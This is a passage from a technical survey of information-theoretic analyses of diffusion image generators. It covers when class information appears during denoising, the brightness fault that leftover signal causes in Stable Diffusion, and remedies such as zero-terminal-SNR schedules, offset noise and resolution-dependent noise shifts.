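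For two classes, let q be the posterior probability of one of them, and let x̂₁ and x̂₂ be the best clean estimates given each class. The distance formula then becomes

dI(F; y_γ)/d(ln γ) = ½ γ · E[ q(1−q) ‖x̂₁ − x̂₂‖² ]

At low noise, the class is nearly certain, so q(1−q) is close to zero, and at high noise, γ is close to zero. The class becomes readable between these extremes. Handke and colleagues prove that, for mixtures of Gaussian classes, this happens around the class transition that Biroli and colleagues calculated. In the earlier example of two classes with 3,072 independent pixels, the peak is at γ ≈ 0.0005 and the transition is at γ ≈ 0.0003.

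The researchers use a trained model to generate images of a known class. At each step, they compare how well the networks with and without the label predict the sampler's move. They use Bayes' rule to convert the accumulated difference into a probability for the class. They start from even odds because the true starting probability, for one class among hundreds, would leave almost no signal to measure.

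Most ImageNet classes in EDM2-XS, a small image generator, had a single peak at intermediate noise. The peak for tiger sharks was broader and at higher noise, while that for paintbrushes was at much lower noise. Perhaps a large area of blue water is enough to suggest a shark, whereas a paintbrush depends on finer shapes. A single "class threshold" for a dataset can therefore hide large differences between classes.

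One experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared the prompt "A wooden chair" with versions that added one detail. The model determined blue walls or a black-and-white style at high noise, but a window or a cat only at lower noise. This fits the frequency argument, since a wall colour covers a large area. But adding a cat to the prompt can also change other parts of the picture, so the curves do not isolate the added detail perfectly.

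Many generators also use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the label. When Handke and colleagues applied it throughout generation, the class became fixed at a higher noise level. These curves describe the guided model's behaviour, so they aren't evidence that noisy photographs contain more information about their class.

Premkumar found that in models that work on pixels, class information was only about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the total information. It came mostly from noisier stages than fine detail did. To test this, Premkumar trained an encoder, without labels, to summarise whatever was useful for denoising within a chosen range of noise levels. For handwritten digits, the encoder's summaries of the least noisy tenth of the process did not group by digit, but its summaries of the rest did.

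### Information about one picture

The curves so far are averages over many pictures. Kong and colleagues had already shown how to measure the information between one picture x₀ and its caption c:

i(x₀; c) = ½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂(y_γ)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(y_γ, c)‖² ] d(ln γ)

The average is over the noise only. For perfect denoisers, the result is the logarithm of how many times more probable the caption makes the picture. It is negative when a misleading caption makes the picture less probable. The squared errors are sums over pixels, so the total splits into a contribution from each pixel. In latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, these "pixels" are positions in the compressed code.

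To measure the effect of a single word, the researchers compared the caption with and without it. The maps show which parts of the picture the word helps to predict. They also tested whether they could use the measure to identify a picture's true caption among versions with the words rearranged. On a test of relations between objects, this worked 69.1% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 51.4% for OpenCLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. So the measure captures some information about word order, even though Stable Diffusion was trained only to denoise.

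Kong and colleagues measure information for each picture, summed over all noise levels. Pan and colleagues measure it at each noise level but average over pictures, so a user can't tell from their result whether one particular noisy photograph still shows its class. Even a measurement for one picture depends on the formula. Replacing the difference in errors with the squared distance between the two estimates gives the same average over all pictures but different values for individual pictures, and those values are never negative.

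### Spatial frequency and network layers

Ho and colleagues and Sclocchi and colleagues disagree about what survives strong noise. The frequency curves support Ho and colleagues, because coarse spatial patterns outlast fine ones. The pixel curves support Sclocchi and colleagues in that the class is not the last thing to disappear. But a mask is a large shape, so its survival doesn't show that small or simple features outlast the class.

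Sclocchi and colleagues based their claim on the early layers of a classifier, which do not correspond to a band of high frequencies. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction, in which a low-level feature can be a part of an object, such as an eye or a mouth. This description complements the one based on frequencies.

A more direct test would use the responses of an early layer as the feature F, which neither Pan and colleagues nor Handke and colleagues did. Comparing the amounts of information in bits would not be enough to settle the dispute, because early-layer responses nearly determine the whole picture. By the data processing inequality, the noisy image therefore carries at least about as much information about them as about the class, at any noise level. Researchers would also need to measure what fraction of the information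 about each feature survives, or how much information the noisy image carries about the early-layer responses once the class is known.

### Training where information disappears fastest

Information curves can also help developers decide how often to train on each noise level. *Noise Scheduling as Information-Guided Allocation in Diffusion Training* (Raya, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called InfoNoise. It keeps a running average of the denoising error at each noise level, converts it into a rate of information loss and shifts training towards the levels where that rate is highest. The network and the loss function stay the same.

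The table compares InfoNoise with the best fixed schedule. The speed-up is how much less training InfoNoise needed to match the best competing result. Lower scores are better, except for text.

| Data | Best fixed schedule | InfoNoise | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no class labels | 2.04 | 1.98 | 1.4× |
| Faces, 64 × 64 pixels | 2.53 | 2.53 | none |
| Fashion-MNIST, black and white only | 0.80 | 0.69 | 3.0× |
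| CIFAR-10, digitized | 9.90 | 3.10 | 3.0× |
| DNA sequences | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2.0× |
| English text (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 2.1× |

The gains on ordinary images are small because developers have spent years tuning schedules for such images. On CIFAR-10 and the faces, the usual schedule already concentrated on the noise levels that InfoNoise found. In the other kinds of data, the information disappears at different noise levels, so a schedule borrowed from images puts much of the training at the wrong levels. When Raya and colleagues shifted a fixed schedule by hand on DNA, training became faster as the schedule approached the measured curve. They did not test high-resolution images.

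On theoretical grounds, Ambrogioni and colleagues recommend setting the number of training examples at each noise level in proportion to the square root of the rate of information loss, rather than the rate itself. Suppose the network learns each noise level separately and its error at level b is α_b/N_b after N_b training examples. For a fixed total number of examples, the sum of these errors is smallest when N_b is proportional to √α_b, and under their assumptions α_b is proportional to the rate of information loss. Real networks share what they learn across noise levels, so the rule is only approximate.

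In their experiments, the square-root rule sped up training by 2.0 to 2.7 times on black-and-white images and DNA, but did slightly worse than the standard schedule on faces (FID 2.56 against 2.53). On black-and-white Fashion-MNIST, it reached 0.89, against 0.69 for InfoNoise. Training in proportion to the rate itself may therefore work better in practice, even though the simplified theory favours the square root.

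## Leftover signal in released image generators

Even a very noisy image carries a little information about its original. A fault in Stable Diffusion showed that one of the most widely used networks uses this information, though a network could in principle ignore a signal that faint. Up to version 2.1, the model produced pictures of medium brightness for every prompt. Lin and colleagues report that a picture's mean brightness was always around 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, even when the prompt was "Solid black color" or "A white background".

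### The brightness fault

The cause was the noise schedule. At its last training step, Stable Diffusion's noisy image is

x_T = 0.068 x₀ + 0.998 ε

This gives an SNR of 0.0047, with noise about 15 times as strong as the signal. Stable Diffusion adds the noise to a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent has four channels of 64 by 64 numbers. A single noisy number contains almost no information about its original value, but averaging all 4,096 numbers in a channel raises the SNR to about 19. If the channel mean varies between pictures with a variance of one, the noisy latent carries about 2.2 bits of information about it, and the best estimate removes 95% of the variance. The four channel means largely set a picture's overall brightness and colour.

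Lin and colleagues calculated the last-step SNR of three common schedules. The last column pools it over 4,096 values.

| Schedule | Coefficient on x₀ at the last step | SNR | SNR of the mean of 4,096 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0064 | 0.00004 | 0.17 |
| Cosine | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 0.00001 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.068 | 0.0047 | 19 |

Only Stable Diffusion's schedule leaves the mean of such a channel easy to read, which explains why the fault was so visible there.

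Generation starts from pure noise, and the mean of 4,096 independent noise values is nearly always close to zero (its standard deviation is 1/64). In training, the mean of the noised input at the last step varies about 4.5 times as much, and a mean near zero almost always comes from a picture of medium brightness. So the network infers medium brightness from the noise.

The prompt is evidence too, but it can lose to the noise. Suppose a prompt for a dark picture implies a channel mean of −2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best denoiser weights each piece of evidence by the inverse of its variance, which is 4 for the prompt and 19 for the noise:

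(4 × (−2) + 19 × 0) / (4 + 19) ≈ −0.35

A denoiser that was perfect on the noisy latents from training would therefore make the same mistake when given pure noise, which training never produces.

Some samplers increased the mismatch by not starting at the last step. With ten sampling steps, the usual implementation of DDIM started at step 901. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, the SNR there is about 0.014, three times as high as at step 1,000, so the network was likely to rely even more on a mean that was only noise.

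### Ending the schedule at zero

Lin and colleagues removed the leftover signal by rescaling the schedule. They subtracted the last value of √ᾱ_t from every value, so that the schedule ends at exactly zero, and then stretched the result to restore the first value. The middle of the schedule hardly changes. At step 500, the SNR falls from about 0.38 to 0.32.

The network also needs a new target, because predicting the noise in a fully noised input only means copying the input. Lin and colleagues switched to v prediction, which Salimans and Ho had introduced in 2022. The target is a mixture of noise and image:

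v_t = √ᾱ_t ε − √(1−ᾱ_t) x₀

At low noise this is almost the noise. At an SNR of zero it is −x₀, so the network has to predict the image, and with nothing to go on but the prompt it learns the average image for that prompt. The clean estimate is

x̂₀ = √ᾱ_t x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) v̂

This formula does not divide by √ᾱ_t, so it never magnifies errors in v̂ when estimating the image. The original Stable Diffusion magnified errors in its noise estimate about 15 times at the last step. Converting v̂ into a noise estimate and then using the standard sampling formula brings the problem back, because that formula divides by zero.

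The other two changes were to the sampler. It now starts at the last step, and it rescales the prediction after classifier-free guidance, which overexposed pictures when the last-step SNR was close to zero. The rescaling brings the prediction's standard deviation part of the way back to its value before guidance.

With these changes, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could produce black pictures and white backgrounds. It is also the model that, as described earlier, predicted nearly the same astronaut from every noise input at its first sampling step. Lin and colleagues compared three versions on 10,000 captions:

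| Version | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Official model | 23.76 |
| Fine-tuned on the researchers' data, no fixes | 22.96 |
| Fine-tuned on the same data, with the fixes | 21.66 |

Further training on the researchers' data accounts for 0.80 of the improvement, and the fixes account for the other 1.30. The fixed version combined all the changes, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the leftover signal, and the black pictures are better evidence of that effect.

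The repaired model still uses the channel means at later steps. With 50 sampling steps, the second is at timestep 980, where the pooled SNR of a channel mean is already about 0.35. But by then the sampler has mixed in the network's first estimate, which came from the prompt, so the mean is no longer just noise.

### Offset noise

In 2023, Nicholas Guttenberg proposed a simpler remedy called offset noise. During training, the program draws one extra random number, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds it to all the noise values in a channel. The mean of the noise then varies much more, so the network can no longer infer the picture's mean from the noisy input with any confidence.

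The table compares the two remedies for the dark prompt above. The last column gives the ideal denoiser's estimate of the channel mean when generation starts from ordinary noise.

| Training | SNR of the channel mean at the last step | Information about the mean (bits) | Estimate for a prompt that implies −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 19 | 2.2 | −0.35 |
| Original schedule with offset noise | 0.46 | 0.27 | −1.8 |
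| Schedule ending at zero | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |

By this calculation, offset noise removes most of the fault. In practice, it let Stable Diffusion produce very bright and very dark pictures. Lin and colleagues object that the sampler's formulas assume independent noise in every pixel, so the pictures may come out brighter or darker than they should, given the data. They also argue that a network trained this way does not use the mean of its input at any step. That seems too strong, because at γ = 1 the channel mean still has an SNR of about 98 with offset noise, so a good denoiser would use it.

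### Putting a signal in by hand

The brightness fault alone is indirect evidence, since something else in the model could have favoured medium brightness. Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models*, tested the explanation by changing only the starting noise. They left Stable Diffusion as it was and added a faint signal of their own, with the same coefficient of 0.068 that the original picture has in training:

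x_T = 0.068 x̃ + 0.998 ε

With the prompt "A glass on the beach", setting the mean of one latent channel in x̃ to different values shifted the brightness or colour of the finished picture consistently with the chosen value. The model and the prompt were the same each time, so this is strong evidence that the network uses the leftover signal.

The method also worked for style. A version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures with white backgrounds did not reproduce the backgrounds when it started from pure noise. It did when Everaert and colleagues drew x̃ from the pixel means and variances of 50 of those pictures. When they instead drew the three lowest frequencies of x̃ at random to match natural images, ordinary Stable Diffusion generated pictures with slightly more varied brightness. That brightness was random, whereas retraining the model lets brightness follow the prompt.

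Leftover signal does not always cause a visible fault. If every number in the latents were an independent Gaussian with variance one, the noisy latents at the last training step would have the same distribution as pure noise, and the network could use all the leftover signal without harming generation. Everaert and colleagues attribute the high quality of most latent diffusion models to their latents being close to Gaussian except at the lowest frequencies. A generator without a brightness fault may therefore use just as much faint signal as Stable Diffusion. The fault shows that the network uses one feature, the channel mean, but not how much of the other available information it uses.

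### Larger pictures need more noise

SDXL, the larger successor to Stable Diffusion, kept the same maximum noise although its pictures had more pixels. Ossa, Doğan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* how Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, adapted SDXL to make anime pictures. They measure noise by σ, its standard deviation when the signal is at full strength, so γ = 1/σ² for data of unit variance. SDXL's maximum σ is 14.6.

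When the prompt was "completely black", the model started from noise with a mean near zero and produced a picture of medium brightness. In other examples, it added white areas that balanced a dark subject, or gave characters hair and clothes in colours that contradicted the prompt. Large features such as limbs close to the viewer were sometimes incoherent, and doubling the maximum noise fixed this.

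Ossa and colleagues retrained the model with v prediction and a noise schedule that ends at σ = 20,000, which is almost pure noise. They found that a much lower maximum σ, around 136 to 317, was enough to stop the model from depending on a readable mean at their standard image size of 832 by 1,216 pixels. At that size, each latent channel has 15,808 numbers, so pooling gives the following values for a channel mean with unit variance.

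| Maximum σ | SNR of one number | SNR of the channel mean | Information about the mean (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6 | 0.0047 | 74 | 3.1 |
| 136 | 0.00005 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 317 | 0.00001 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The network thus stopped relying on the mean at about the noise level where the mean becomes unreadable in theory. This suggests it used the signal at nearly every noise level where the signal was readable. The agreement is only rough, because the actual variance of the mean may not be one and the NovelAI report does not describe how the researchers found the range.

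The report also suggests, as a rule of thumb, doubling the maximum noise whenever the side length doubles. Doubling the side length quadruples the number of pixels, so the SNR has to fall to a quarter to keep the pooled SNR the same. Ossa and colleagues call this an upper bound because it assumes that the added pixels only repeat what the others show.

The right maximum noise level also differs from picture to picture. Esteves and Makadia (2026), in *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules*, set it from each picture's frequency spectrum, so that at the last step the noise exceeds the strongest wave pattern by a fixed factor. With a factor of 100, the strongest pattern would have an SNR of 0.01. In one of their examples, a picture with weak coarse structure, an ordinary cosine schedule had destroyed the signal halfway through, so the remaining steps were wasted.

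On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, their smaller model reached an FID of 1.42 with 256 sampling steps, compared with 1.68 with 512 steps for the same design with a standard schedule. Using the median of their schedules for every picture gave 1.61, so most of the gain came from adapting to the individual picture. But the network's inputs changed along with the noise. They also include the highest and lowest noise levels of the picture's schedule, which reveal how strong the picture's coarse and fine structure is. For generation, a small separate model draws those properties at random before the sampler starts.

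### Generators in 2025 and 2026

Most newer generators avoid the original fault by design. According to *AsyncDiff* (2025), flow matching has become the dominant method in recent image generators. Its usual forward process is Stable Diffusion 3's straight-line mixing, x_t = (1−t) x₀ + t ε, which ends at pure noise. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) describes flow matching as the method behind modern open-weight image models, and *VIGOR* (2026) reports that several of the best open-source video generators use the same formula. The video model CogVideoX keeps an older kind of schedule but ends it at an SNR of effectively zero. *TAPESTRY* (2026), which uses CogVideoX's schedule in a model for both video generation and robot control, derives that, as expected, a one-step prediction from pure noise is approximately the average video for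 the given conditions.

A forward process that ends at pure noise does not guarantee much training there. Developers often draw t from a logit-normal distribution, which favours medium noise and has a density of zero at t = 1. They then shift the draws towards higher noise. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) gives the shift for the image generator FLUX.1, which is equivalent to

t/(1−t) = e^μ · t₀/(1−t₀)

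Here t₀ is the original draw, and μ depends on the image's resolution. The ratio t/(1−t) is the σ of the NovelAI report, so the shift multiplies σ by e^μ and divides the SNR by e^(2μ).

For images, *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (2026) follows the settings of the newer FLUX.2, which are a logit-normal distribution with the noise multiplied by 4.63. It also mentions earlier work that used a uniform distribution and a factor of 6.93. The table shows how much of the training takes place at very high noise, assuming the standard logit-normal.

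| Distribution of t | Multiplier | Training examples with σ above 14.6 | With σ above 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 1 | 0.4% | 1 in 2 million |
| Logit-normal | 4.63 | 13% | 0.04% |
| Uniform | 6.93 | 32% | 4.8% |

Without a shift, the network would see almost no examples above Stable Diffusion's old maximum noise level. The network's behaviour on pure noise would then depend on how well it extrapolates from lower levels, and some bias towards medium brightness could return. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching* mixes in uniformly distributed examples at high noise to try to prevent this. Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, reported benefits from a version of the logit-normal distribution whose density stays constant beyond its peak.

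Developers now commonly shift the noise with resolution, but the usual formula can shift it too far. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes this formula, which makes μ a linear function of the number of latent tokens, the patches into which the network divides the picture. The noise multiplier therefore grows exponentially with that number. For pictures about 2,000 pixels wide, this crowded training into a narrow range of noise levels and slowed it considerably. The suggested replacement makes μ grow with the logarithm of the token count, so that the multiplier is √n/20 for n tokens. Doubling the side length then quadruples n and doubles the noise, as in the NovelAI report's rule of thumb.

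Video needs still more noise because its frames resemble one another. If nothing moved, averaging the frames would remove much of the noise. *Factorized-Dreamer* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) therefore multiplies the SNR by 256²/(T·H·W) for a video of T frames, each H by W pixels. For 16 frames of 512 by 512 pixels, this divides the SNR by 64. The paper also rescales the schedule to end at zero SNR. The formula treats every pixel in every frame as a repeated reading of the same thing, which overstates the redundancy in a video with a lot of motion. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching* instead tried a range of shifts in its video experiments to find one that worked.

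### SNR mismatch during sampling

Starting from pure noise removes the mismatch at the beginning of generation, but another can develop later. The network receives a step number along with the unfinished image, and in training the step number fixes the SNR. During generation, errors build up, and the image's SNR can differ from the one that step number had in training.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, first gave a trained network images with more or less noise than the step number implied. Its noise predictions were too large when the image had too much noise and too small when it had too little. They then compared the network's predictions for real images, noised to each step, with its predictions for unfinished generated images at the same step. The predictions for the generated images were larger at every step, so the researchers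 concluded that generated images have a lower SNR than they should. This evidence is indirect, because an unfinished generated image has no original from which to calculate its SNR, and other defects could also enlarge the predictions.

The sampling formula gives one reason to expect the effect. At each step, the sampler uses the posterior mean in place of the unknown clean image. The mean varies less than real images do, so each step loses a little of the signal's variance. This loss is proportional to the square of the step size, so it should matter less when the sampler takes more steps.

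Yu and colleagues correct the mismatch by moving the unfinished image slightly away from the network's clean estimate after each step, by different amounts for coarse and fine detail. This takes almost no extra time and needs no retraining. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the FID of one older model from 13.19 to 7.57 with 20 steps and from 5.55 to 4.16 with 50. The smaller gain with 50 steps is consistent with a mismatch that shrinks as the steps get smaller. A model that already had another correction improved only from 2.13 to 2.12. For FLUX, the paper shows sample pictures, made with only 10 steps, that have less overexposure and smoothing. It is therefore unclear how much current generators would benefit at their normal settings.

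### Leftover signal as a fingerprint

In *Proto-LeakNet*, Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato (2026) propose using leftover signal to identify which generator made a picture of a face. Their program encodes the picture with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, adds a little noise at steps 0, 5 and 10, and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier's area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it separates one source from the rest, averaged 98.13% over the known sources (50% is chance).

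The result shows that generated faces contain traces of their source, but it does not show that the traces come from signal left over at the last training step. The classifier is given pictures that are almost clean (if the schedule has the usual 1,000 steps, the SNR at step 10 is still about 1,600), so it can use any peculiarity of a generator, such as the texture its autoencoder produces. By the data processing inequality, adding noise cannot reveal information that the picture did not already contain, though it might help a particular classifier learn. The paper's theoretical argument also relies on a correlation between the clean image and the added noise, but the forward process draws the noise independently of the image.

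A more direct test would compare pictures from one generator before and after a change like the one Lin and colleagues made to Stable Diffusion, with the same autoencoder and training data. If the leftover signal causes the fingerprint, the fingerprint should weaken when the noise schedule ends at zero signal.
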